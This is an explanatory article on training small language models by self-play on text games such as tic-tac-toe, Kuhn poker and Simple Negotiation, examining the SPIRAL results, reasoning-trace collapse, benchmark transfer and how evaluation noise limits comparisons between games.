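# Which kinds of games improve reasoning when language models train by self-play

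## Games, self-play and what counts as transfer

In self-play, the same program plays every side of a game and learns from the outcomes. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and DeepMind's Go programs used it in the 2010s to surpass the best human players. Each of these programs became good only at the game it played. Since 2025, several research groups have trained large language models through self-play on simple text games and have reported that the models' scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests rise, although the games contain no such problems.

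Transfer is a change in performance, for better or worse, on tasks that were not part of training, compared with the same model before it played any games. Researchers have trained models on different games, including tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker, bargaining over resources and the cooperative card game Hanabi. It is not obvious which features of these games matter, or whether the choice of game matters much.

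### How a language model learns from a game

A language model writes text one piece at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution it computes from the text so far. In a game, the model reads the rules and the current position. It then writes a reasoning trace, the text in which it works towards a decision, followed by a move in a fixed format. The game software extracts the move, updates the position and passes the turn to the other player. When the game ends, the software computes an outcome, for instance +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that the text it wrote in games with good outcomes becomes more likely and the text it wrote in games with bad outcomes less likely.

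When a model wins a game, training makes its whole reasoning trace more likely, including any unsound steps. Nobody grades the reasoning itself, so the method relies on many games to distinguish the reasoning habits that tend to win.

"Good" here means better than expected. The algorithm computes an advantage, *A = R − b*, where *R* is the actual outcome and *b*, the advantage baseline, is the expected outcome. The update is proportional to *A* times the gradient of log π(*y*), where π(*y*) is the probability the model gave to the text *y* it wrote. Suppose that at some stage of training the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4, because moving first helps. A draw then has an advantage of −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second, so the update makes the first player's text less likely and the second player's more likely.

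In self-play, one model plays both sides of a game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) uses a single set of parameters for both players, and the prompt assigns the model the role of Player 0 or Player 1. The opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, so the games do not become too easy. The reward comes from the game's result, which software can determine, whereas training on mathematics usually requires problems with known answers.

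In a zero-sum game, the outcome averaged over both seats is always zero, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GameSmith*, a system that generates new games for self-play. A model's average result against itself therefore cannot rise, however well it comes to play, and evidence of progress has to come from other opponents or from tests. In a cooperative game the average can rise, because both seats can do better at once.

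### Three axes and four games

Games differ in several ways at once, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

The payoff axis is how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In a cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, their interests partly agree and partly conflict, as in most real negotiation. On the information axis, a game is open if every player sees the whole position, and it has hidden information if some player cannot see a relevant fact, such as a card. The third axis is content, which is what the player has to think and write about: squares on a grid, cards and odds, sums, or conversation.

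| Game | Payoff | Information | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Zero-sum | Open | 3×3 grid |
| Kuhn poker | Zero-sum | Hidden (the opponent's card) | Cards, bets, odds |
| Simple Negotiation | Mixed-motive in its rules, zero-sum in its scoring | Hidden (the opponent's valuations) | Arithmetic, dialogue |
| Hanabi | Cooperative | Hidden (one's own cards) | Cards, hints |

Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker are both zero-sum, but Kuhn poker adds hidden information and chance. Hanabi has both of these and is also cooperative, so a difference in transfer between tic-tac-toe and Hanabi would not by itself show that cooperation was the cause.

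In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking a square, and the first to complete a line of three wins. Two competent players always draw. The main tactic beyond blocking is the fork, a move that threatens two lines at once.

Kuhn poker is a simplified two-player poker game that game theorists study. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays out of play. The first player checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, the other player either calls, matching the chip, or folds. After a check, the second player can check or bet, and if they bet, the first player must call or fold. If neither player folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains two chips if a bet was called and one chip otherwise, according to the payoffs listed in *Pgx* (2023), a library of game simulators.

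The game is small, but playing it well requires some probability. A player with the jack who faces a bet loses two chips by calling and one by folding, so they should fold. With the queen, the right choice depends on how often the opponent bluffs. If the opponent holds the king with probability *q*, calling yields 2(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 2 − 4*q* chips on average and folding yields −1, so calling is better when *q* is below 3/4. If the opponent always bets the king and bets the jack with probability β, then *q* = 1/(1 + β), and the player should call when β exceeds 1/3. This calculation is in chips, whereas the reward that Liu and colleagues use in training is only −1, 0 or +1 for the whole game.

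In Simple Negotiation, two players each have a stock of wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, and a private list of what a unit of each resource is worth. They talk, propose swaps, and accept or refuse them until a set number of turns has passed.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who win or lose together. The deck has five colours with cards numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order, for a maximum score of 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. Discarding recovers a token. Three misplayed cards end the game. Hints are scarce, so a good player infers more from a hint than its literal content by asking why the teammate chose to give it now.

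### TextArena and the scoring of Simple Negotiation

Liu and colleagues take their three games, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, from *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source collection of text-based games. The software shows the player a description of the position, checks that the reply is a legal move, and returns the rewards at the end. The games share a programming interface, so training code can switch between them with little change. The collection also has an online leaderboard where models play one another and human visitors.

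It had more than 57 games when first released in 2025 and 74 by the time the paper appeared (16 for one player, 47 for two and 11 for larger groups), though the paper marks some of these as not yet fully implemented. Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) put the number above 100 in *Skill Issue*. In their setup, a player who submits an invalid move gets a chance to correct it and loses immediately if the correction fails. A weak model can therefore win more games just by learning to format its moves correctly.

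Guertler and colleagues also tag each game with the skills they think it exercises. They tag tic-tac-toe with strategic planning and logical reasoning but not spatial thinking, although Liu and colleagues chose the game to train spatial reasoning. Both groups made these judgements from the rules, before any training.

In Simple Negotiation, a trade can increase the value of both players' goods. In an invented example, Ann starts with ten units of wheat and Ben with ten units of wood. A unit of wheat is worth 6 to Ann and 8 to Ben, and a unit of wood is worth 10 to Ann and 6 to Ben, so each begins with goods worth 60. They swap five wheat for five wood. Ann's goods are now worth 5 × 6 + 5 × 10 = 80, and Ben's are worth 5 × 8 + 5 × 6 = 70. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, distinguishes value creation, which increases the total gain, from value claiming, which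 increases one side's share of it. In this trade the total gain is 30 and Ann's share is two thirds.

According to *Create a Game*, a TextArena guide for developers, the game ends at the turn limit and the software picks the winner by total resource value. Ann has 80 and Ben has 70, so Ann wins. (The guide doesn't specify whether the software compares final totals or gains since the start, but Ann wins either way because both players started at 60.) If they had not traded, the game would have been a draw. Accepting the deal therefore raised Ben's total by 10 but lowered his reward from 0 to −1.

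The same holds at almost any exchange rate. If Ann gives *x* wheat for *y* wood, she gains 10*y* − 6*x* and Ben gains 8*x* − 6*y*. The gains are equal only when *y*/*x* = 7/8. Trading seven wood for eight wheat leaves both with 82, which the software scores as a draw, the same result as not trading. A player trained on this reward has reason to trade only when it expects to gain more than its opponent. It has to guess whether it will, because it cannot see the opponent's valuations.

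Liu and colleagues give the two players opposite rewards in every game, including negotiation, and Li and colleagues likewise score all their negotiation games as zero-sum. Models are therefore trained to compete, although descriptions of the negotiation game are less adversarial. Guertler and colleagues describe it as "reaching mutually beneficial agreements", and in a prompt of the same form in *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), the player's task is to increase the total value of its own resources. The negotiation results from Liu's and Li's groups are evidence about zero-sum contests that involve bargaining, but only weak evidence about mixed-motive bargaining, in which each side keeps what it gains.

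### The models and the tests

The models in these experiments are small and open, so anyone can download and retrain them. The most common is Qwen3-4B-Base, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has about four billion parameters. "Base" means that it has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues also train models with seven and eight billion parameters. Even with the four-billion-parameter model, one of their runs took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors, a type of data-centre chip. All of these models are far less capable than the best models of late 2026, and their gains may come from learning habits that a stronger model already has.

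Most groups measure transfer with a selection of the same tests. The scores below are the ones Liu and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B-Base before it trained on any games. The last column gives the standard error of each score, in percentage points, when the model attempts each question once.

| Test | Content | Questions | Score (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | School competition problems | 500 | 73.4 | 2.0 |
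| AIME 2024 | Selective US school contest | 30 | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| AIME 2025 | The same contest a year later | 30 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| AMC 2023 | Contest that leads to the AIME | 40 | 42.4 | 7.8 |
| Minerva Math | University-level quantitative science | 272 | 29.4 | 2.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems (the usual English, text-only mathematics part) | 675 | 33.3 | 1.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science, four options | 198 | 30.6 | 3.3 |
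| MMLU-Pro | Many subjects, up to ten options | 12,032 | 47.2 | 0.5 |

If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With fresh questions of the same kind, the score would fall within two standard errors of its true level about 95 per cent of the time. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so one or two lucky answers can make a model appear to improve by half its starting score. On GPQA-Diamond, guessing alone yields 25 per cent, and the starting model scores less than two standard errors above that.

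Liu and colleagues reduce the error by averaging 32 attempts per question on AIME and AMC, which removes most of the effect of random variation in the model's answers. Averaging does not add problems, and the formula then gives an upper limit on the error. When two models answer the same questions, the error of the difference between their scores is usually smaller than with separate sets, because a hard question tends to be hard for both.

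Papers often summarise transfer as the plain average of the test scores, which gives MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, the same weight as AIME 2025, with 30. For the eight scores above, with one attempt per question, the standard error of that average is about 1.5 points, and the 100 questions of AIME and AMC account for roughly four fifths of its variance. A ten-point rise in the average is far larger than this error, but a difference of one or two points between two games could easily be due to chance. The standard error also leaves out variation between training runs, since the same model trained on the same game with a different random seed will finish with somewhat different scores.

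## SPIRAL: three zero-sum games, together and one at a time

Liu and colleagues used their training method, SPIRAL, to train several models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation together. They also trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on one game each. These single-game runs are the most direct evidence about which games help, but their results differ only slightly, so it matters how the training works and how precisely the tests measure its effect.

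### One model in both seats

Each prompt in SPIRAL contains the player's role, the position and the earlier moves. The earlier moves matter in Kuhn poker and in negotiation, where a player has to infer hidden facts from the opponent's behaviour. The algorithm treats the model's whole reply, of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), as a single action.

The only reward is a player's final outcome, and training applies it to every reply that the player wrote, with no discount for early moves. The update for one game is proportional to

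Σₚ *A*ₚ Σₜ ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *p* runs over the two players, *t* runs over that player's turns, *s*ₜ is the prompt and *y*ₜ the reply. If Player 0 wins a game of tic-tac-toe on the ninth move, all five of its replies become more likely and all four of Player 1's replies become less likely.

An obvious advantage baseline would be the average outcome of recent games, but over both seats of a zero-sum game that average is always zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Liu and colleagues instead keep a separate running average for each game and each role, a technique they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. After each game, the player's outcome *R* updates the average for that game and role, and the advantage follows:

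*b* ← α*b* + (1 − α)*R*

*A* = *R* − *b*

SPIRAL sets α to 0.95, so a new outcome makes up 5 per cent of the average and loses half its weight after about 14 more games of the same kind.

Suppose that Player 0 has recently averaged +0.25 in some game and Player 1 has averaged −0.25. If Player 0 wins, its baseline rises to 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.2875, and its advantage is 1 − 0.2875 = 0.7125. Player 1's advantage is −0.7125. If Player 1 wins instead, its baseline becomes 0.95 × (−0.25) + 0.05 × 1 = −0.1875, and its advantage is 1.1875. A win from the weaker seat thus carries 1.67 times the weight of a win from the stronger one. (Because the average takes in the new outcome before the subtraction, *A* is always 0.95 times the gap between the outcome and the old average. This scales the update slightly and has no other effect.)

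The running average also adjusts as the advantage of each player position changes. In self-play, the first player won 42.7 per cent of games before training, 53.2 per cent after 256 steps and 62.4 per cent after 400, so a baseline fixed at the start would have had the wrong sign by the end.

Subtracting a constant from *R* leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the expected value of ∇ log π(*y*) is zero, and so is any constant times it. The baseline reduces the variance of individual updates. Without it, training pushes up most of the text from the favoured seat and pushes down most from the other, regardless of quality, and these pushes cancel only over many games.

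### The collapse of reasoning traces

When Liu and colleagues ran the same training without the separate averages, the model stopped reasoning. Its traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 updates, and its replies became little more than a move such as "bet". (In a blog post about the work, they describe a fall from 3,500 characters over 200 steps.) Around step 150, the model's average score on the mathematics tests dropped from 35 to 12 per cent. With the separate averages, traces stayed between 1,300 and 1,500 characters.

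The model may have failed to recover because its updates became too small. Without the separate averages, the gradients spiked erratically and then fell almost to zero after step 200. When a model gives one short reply with near certainty, the gradient of log π is close to zero, so further games barely change the model. SPIRAL also applies no penalty for drifting from the starting model, a common safeguard in this kind of training, and its reward does not favour long traces over short ones.

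Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates, but the arithmetic only partly supports this. If every game ends in +1 or −1 and the stronger seat averages +0.25, subtracting the baseline lowers the mean square of the advantage only from 1 to about 0.94. For this noise to explain the collapse, the seats must have been much more unequal in some games than on average, or small differences must have accumulated over many updates.

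Whatever the mechanism, two runs with the same games and rewards but different baselines produced one model that improved at mathematics and another that lost most of its mathematical ability. The mathematics score fell just as the traces disappeared, so at least part of what transfers is how much the model writes before it answers, whether that helps or hurts.

### Results on several models

The table shows average scores on the eight tests, taken from the revised version of the paper, for models trained on all three games. The imitation column shows a control experiment in which the model copies recorded games.

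| Model | Start | Imitation | SPIRAL | Gain from SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

The three base models gain between 8 and 10.5 points. The other two models, which had further training before they played any games, gain 2 points or less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had been trained to follow instructions, and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B had been trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Liu and colleagues also trained a newer instruction-following model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They report averages of 74.1 before and 75.9 after, but the eight scores they list average 74.3 and 75.3, a gain of 1 point.

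Qwen3-4B-Base improves on every test, with gains from 4.8 points on MATH500 to 19.2 on AMC 2023. Its gain on MMLU-Pro is 11.3 points, or about 1,360 more correct answers, which is too large to come from random variation in the answers. Most of MMLU-Pro is not mathematics, so the effect extends beyond contest problems.

Small gains, such as DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B's 1.1 points on AIME 2024, need more care. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated the same model on five computing clusters, and its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 6 points with the hardware. They also re-tested published models and found that reinforcement learning had brought little or no statistically significant improvement to distilled models, whereas base models had gained more. The results in the table follow the same pattern. The DeepSeek model's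 1.8-point gain on MMLU-Pro is better evidence that self-play helped it, because the standard error there is about half a point.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on the Math-12k problem set, which raised its average benchmark score from 34.0 to 46.0. Training on games alone raised it to 44.5, a gain of 10.5 points compared with 12 from mathematics. The mathematics-trained model did better on MATH500 (83.0 against 78.2) and slightly worse on MMLU-Pro (56.8 against 58.5). Training on mathematics and then games gave an average of 48.1, and the reverse order gave 46.5. The two kinds of training overlap heavily in what they teach, since entirely separate skills should have brought the average closer to 56.5, the sum of both gains added to the starting score.

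### Imitation and fixed opponents

Training on written reasoning about games might help a model even without self-play. To test this, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, play the games against itself. They collected 25,000 winning records, each with the winner's reasoning, and trained the smaller models to reproduce them.

Imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 34.0 to 39.7, a little over half of the gain from self-play. Training on about twice as many records (52,000) for a single pass gave the same average. For Qwen3-8B-Base, imitation gave about two thirds of the self-play gain, and for Octothinker-8B-Base only 15 per cent. Imitation lowered the scores of DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 by about 2 points each.

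Self-play did better than imitation on every model, so it does not work merely by exposing the model to text about poker and tic-tac-toe. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of game content, because the records also contain a stronger model's reasoning style, and a small model might gain from copying that style on any subject.

In a second control, Liu and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning but changed the opponent. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker alone, against either itself or one of two fixed models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

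| Opponent in Kuhn poker | Eight-test average | Change from start |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 43.4 | +9.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 | −0.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 | −4.4 |

The model's win rate against Gemini rose from zero at step 16 to 37.5 per cent at step 128 and 62.5 per cent at step 384, but its test scores ended slightly below where they began. Liu and colleagues conclude that it learned to exploit weaknesses in one unchanging opponent and then had no further pressure to improve. When the model trained by self-play instead, its win rate against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50 and 53 per cent throughout.

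Another, simpler reason may be that it is hard to win at all early in training. A player that loses every game always receives −1, so its baseline approaches −1, its advantage approaches zero, and it learns almost nothing from the games. A weak model playing against itself still wins about half the time, because its opponent is just as weak.

Game lengths show how weak the starting model is. Before training, self-play games lasted 1.7 moves on average, although a complete game of tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many of them must have ended because a player submitted an invalid move. By step 128 the average was 7.6 moves. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why training collapsed completely against a third kind of opponent, which moved at random. Against this opponent, the model has to produce valid moves for a whole game before it can earn a reward, and the chance of doing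 so shrinks exponentially with the length of the game. If each reply has a 70 per cent chance of being valid, for example, the chance of five valid replies in a row is only 17 per cent. In self-play, the model gets a reward if it keeps making valid moves slightly longer than the copy it plays against.

Each setup was run only once, and a fixed opponent closer to the model's own strength might have worked better. Still, changing the opponent while keeping the same game moved the average by almost 14 points, much more than any change of game did in these experiments.

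### One game at a time

Liu and colleagues first published the comparison between games in the appendix of the paper's June 2025 version. The revised version's appendix also includes it, but with different numbers. All scores are averages over eight tests for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training games | June 2025 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Kuhn poker | 41.4 | 43.4 |
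| Simple Negotiation | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 42.7 | 41.3 |
| All three | 42.3 | 44.5 |

In the June figures, training on any one game produces most of the gain from training on all three. Negotiation, the lowest, gives 6.9 of the 9.2 points, and the single games are within 1.4 points of each other. Tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information, chance or conversation, gives almost exactly the same score as Kuhn poker, which has hidden information and chance. If calculating odds is the valuable part of poker, it is unclear why a game without odds does as well.

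In the revised figures, Kuhn poker rises by 2 points and becomes clearly the best single game. The combination of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, which was the best of all in June, falls by 1.4 points and ends up 2.1 points below Kuhn poker alone. If these differences are real, adding tic-tac-toe to poker does harm, and adding negotiation as well more than reverses it. That would be a strange interaction, and noise is a more plausible explanation.

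Liu and colleagues still quote the June ranges beside the revised table, 40.0 to 41.4 for single games and 42.3 to 42.7 for combinations, and write that training on several games consistently does better. That was true of the June numbers, but in the revised numbers one of the two combinations scores lower than one single game and the same as another.

The three-game model beats the best single-game model in both versions, by 0.9 and 1.1 points, or a tenth of the total gain. Training is fixed at 400 steps, so the three-game model trains only about a third as long on each game. If its lead is real, it comes from variety rather than extra training.

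The blog post gives a third set of numbers, with mathematics gains of 5.2 points for tic-tac-toe, 8.7 for Kuhn poker and 4.8 for negotiation, which makes poker look far superior. These figures are hard to reconcile with the June table, where training on tic-tac-toe raised the average score on eight tests by 8.2 points. If the gain on the six mathematics tests was only 5.2, the average gain on the other two, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, must have been about 17. In the revised table, it was about 9. The blog post makes the ranking of the games look much firmer than the full results support.

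### Testing the ranking against noise

The June AIME scores are all multiples of 1/30, as a single attempt at each problem would produce. Averages over 32 attempts can differ by as little as a tenth of a point. To measure how much single-attempt scores vary, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

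With one attempt per question, the squared standard errors of the tic-tac-toe model's scores in the revised table, in squared percentage points, are 61.9 for AMC 2023, 38.5 for AIME 2025, 30.0 for AIME 2024, 11.8 for GPQA-Diamond, 9.0 for Minerva Math, 3.7 for MATH500, 3.5 for OlympiadBench and 0.2 for MMLU-Pro. They add up to 158.6, so the standard error of the average is √158.6 / 8 ≈ 1.6 points. This is slightly more than both the starting model's 1.5 points and the June spread between the three games.

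This is the error of one model's score. If two models answered separate sets of questions, the squared errors would add, and the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. All the models here answered the same questions, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for that case:

SE(*A* − *B*) = √(SE(*A*)² + SE(*B*)² − 2ρ SE(*A*) SE(*B*)),

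where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across questions.

Suppose model A solves 24 of the 40 problems in AMC 2023 and model B solves 22, a difference of 5 percentage points. If these scores came from separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be 11 points. If instead the models took the same test and agreed on 30 problems, either both right or both wrong, while A alone solved six of the rest and B alone solved four, only those ten problems would distinguish them. Comparing the models problem by problem would then lower the standard error to 7.9 points, but a 5-point difference would still be well within chance.

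*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, for scores from single attempts, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In Miller's formula, this corresponds to a correlation of one half. For the SPIRAL specialists, it gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so two games would have to differ by about 3.1 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The June difference between the best and worst game is 1.4 points, which is below that threshold. Each game's gain over the starting model is at least 6.9 points, more than twice the threshold.

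The specialists' results may agree more closely than those of an average pair because they all descend from the same starting model, but testing with single attempts limits this agreement. Wang models a test with average score *p* by assuming that the chance of success varies across questions according to a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution. The variance of these chances is *p*(1 − *p*)/2, which is half of the total variance *p*(1 − *p*) of a single attempt, and the other half comes from luck in the particular answer. Two models with identical chances on every question would therefore have a correlation of only one half. For the June difference of 1.4 points to be significant, the correlation would have to be about 0.9.

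Averaging over repeated attempts removes the luck in single attempts, which helps a great deal when the models are similar. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If two typical models answer separate sets of questions once, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different. Giving both models the same questions lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. An experiment with the same eight tests could therefore distinguish games that differ by a point or two if it averaged many attempts on every test and compared the models question by question.

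Liu and colleagues' revised version reports averages over 32 attempts for AIME and AMC, but the tic-tac-toe row seems to be an exception. The tic-tac-toe model scores 10.0 and 13.3 on the two AIME tests and 55.0 on AMC, which correspond to exactly 3, 4 and 22 correct answers. If these were averages over 32 attempts, the chance of all three being whole numbers would be about 1 in 33,000. The row's overall average also hasn't changed since June. The row is most likely the old single-attempt result, while the Kuhn poker results are newer and more precise. If so, Kuhn poker's 2.1-point lead over tic-tac-toe is no better established than the June differences.

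Kuhn poker's 3.3-point lead over negotiation in the revised table is better supported, since both rows appear to come from repeated attempts. About 80 per cent of the lead comes from AIME and AMC. On the other five tests, Kuhn poker leads by an average of only 1 point. Wang found that when two models answer the same MATH500 questions, the error from the choice of questions is typically less than half the error from luck in single answers. If the ratio is half on AIME and AMC, the 3.3-point lead has a standard error of about 1 point and would be statistically significant for these two models.

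### Variation between training runs

However, a difference in scores between two models trained on different games could come from variation between training runs rather than from the games. The June version contains no repeated training runs. In the revised version, Liu and colleagues repeated the three-game training and the imitation training with three seeds each. The three-game training scored 44.5 ± 0.5 and the imitation training scored 39.6 ± 0.4, which confirms that self-play does better than imitation for this model. They report no repeats of the single-game training.

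The figure of ±0.5 would not establish that a lead of 3.3 points is real, even if it applied to the single games too. A spread calculated from only three runs is very uncertain. If ±0.5 is their standard deviation, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.3 and 3 points. All three runs also used the same questions, so the figure leaves out the error from the choice of questions, an omission that Wang criticises in other evaluations.

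Scores vary more on individual tests than on average. On AIME 2024, the three-game model scored 18.8 ± 2.5. With 32 attempts, random variation in the answers can account for at most 1.3 points of that spread, so the training runs must have differed too. If single-game runs vary as much, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points on this test. The model trained on Kuhn poker scored 6.5 points higher than the one trained on negotiation, which is their second-largest gap on any test but less than two standard deviations.

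The size of run-to-run variation also has to be measured for the games and tests in question, rather than taken from other studies. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, the differences were larger than question and answer noise would predict on one test and smaller on another.

The two versions of the table are a rough substitute. From June to the revision, the averages for the five kinds of game training changed by 0, +2.0, 0, −1.4 and +2.2 points. The typical (root-mean-square) change is about 1.5 points, even though one row was probably copied and the training games stayed the same. Part of this may come from the switch to repeated attempts. Still, the pair of games fell from first place among the five to a tie for third.

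MMLU-Pro is the only test with enough questions to compare the games closely, with a standard error of about half a point. The starting model scores 47.2 in the revised table. After training on a single game, it scores 57.7 with either tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker and 57.0 with negotiation.

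## Does each game teach the skill it demands?

Models trained on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation finish with similar average scores, but one might have improved mainly at geometry and another at probability. Liu and colleagues chose each game to train a different skill. They expected tic-tac-toe to train spatial reasoning, which should help with geometry, and Kuhn poker to train probabilistic reasoning, which should help with questions about chance and expected value. They expected Simple Negotiation to train "strategic optimization", which should help with allocating resources under several constraints.

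The evidence for which skill each game teaches comes from a trained model's written output and from tests on games that the models never trained on. Matching games to skills also depends on an assumption about what each game requires, which we can check by working through a few decisions.

### One decision from each game

On a tic-tac-toe grid numbered row by row from 1 (top left) to 9 (bottom right), X holds the opposite corners 1 and 9, O holds the centre, and O is to move. If O takes a third corner, say 3, X replies at 7, which blocks O's diagonal and creates a fork on 1-4-7 and 7-8-9. If O takes an edge square such as 2, it threatens 2-5-8, X has to block at 8, and careful play leads to a draw. By symmetry, the same is true of the other edge squares, so O has four moves that draw and two that lose.

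O can find this out by going through the moves and asking how X would reply to each. This is analysis by cases, and it needs very little geometry. The game can even be played without a grid. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the rows of a tic-tac-toe grid are labeled, from top to bottom, 2, 7, 6; 9, 5, 1; and 4, 3, 8, the eight winning triples are exactly the eight lines of tic-tac-toe. A language model receives the position as text, so it can play from a list of triples without picturing a board.

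Liu and colleagues quote a Kuhn poker trace in which the model holds the jack and faces a bet. It calculates 0 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −2 chips for calling and −1 for folding, and concludes that it should fold. This has the form of an expected-value calculation, but the jack loses every showdown, so the model is comparing two certain losses. A player facing a bet needs to estimate the odds only when holding the queen.

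Optimal play also requires bluffing, and at particular rates. Game theorists define it through the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker programs that learn to exploit weak opponents, lists the equilibrium probabilities for Kuhn poker, where α can be any number from 0 to 1/3:

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
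|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens with a bet | α | 0 | 3α |
| First player calls after checking | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

To see where such numbers come from, suppose the first player bets with the jack. Half the time the opponent holds the king, calls and wins two chips. Otherwise the opponent holds the queen and calls with some probability *c*. The first player's average result is

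½ × (−2) + ½ × (−2*c* + (1 − *c*)) = −½ − 3*c*/2.

Checking with the jack loses one chip. Bluffing loses less than that on average if *c* is below 1/3 and more if *c* is above 1/3. At 1/3, the average losses are equal, so calculating expected value does not tell a player how often to bluff.

The bluffing rate matters because an opponent can exploit a wrong one. If the second player never bluffs, the first player can safely fold the queen to every bet and open with a bet on every king, which turns an average loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand into a gain of 1/18. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021), which extends the solution to larger decks, points out that equilibrium play involves some deception. A mathematics problem has no opponent to deceive, so the bluffing rates are unlikely to transfer. The habit of putting a number on each option is more likely to help.

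Simple Negotiation looks more like a mathematics problem. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the players trade wood and gold and value them in opposite ways. Suppose a player has six wood and values wood at 5 and gold at 15, while the opponent values wood at 15 and gold at 5. The opponent offers three gold for *w* wood. The player gains 45 − 5*w* and the opponent gains 15*w* − 15, so both benefit if *w* is from 2 to 6. A player maximising their own total should look for the smallest *w* the opponent will accept, which is a small constrained optimisation problem.

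But training rewards only the player who finishes ahead, as in the trade between Ann and Ben, so guessing the hidden values matters more than finding a good allocation.

### Reasoning patterns in games and mathematics

To find out what transfers, Liu and colleagues analysed the traces of the model trained on Kuhn poker. They gave samples of up to 40 traces to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and asked it to describe whatever patterns recurred. This produced three patterns: case-by-case analysis, expected-value calculation and pattern recognition. GPT-4.1 then searched for them in 290 game records and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems, taken from the start, an intermediate stage and the end of training. These are the shares late in training:

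| Pattern | Games (%) | Mathematics solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72 | 71 |
| Pattern recognition | 35 | 45 |
| Expected-value calculation | 78 | 28 |

Liu and colleagues interpret the first row as almost complete transfer, the second as amplification and the third as limited transfer. But similar rates in games and mathematics do not show that the model carried a habit from one to the other, since people and models often split mathematics problems into cases without training on games. The change within mathematics during training is more informative. The share of mathematics solutions that used expected-value calculations rose from 12 to 28 per cent, while the share of games that used them rose from 15 to 78 per cent.

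Over the same period, the average mathematics score rose 8.4 points, from 31.2 to 39.6. Expected-value reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because most problems on these tests do not involve chance. To explain it all, roughly half of the additional solutions that use expected-value reasoning would have to be to problems the model would otherwise have got wrong. Case analysis is a more plausible cause because it applies to more problems, and tic-tac-toe requires it at least as much as poker does.

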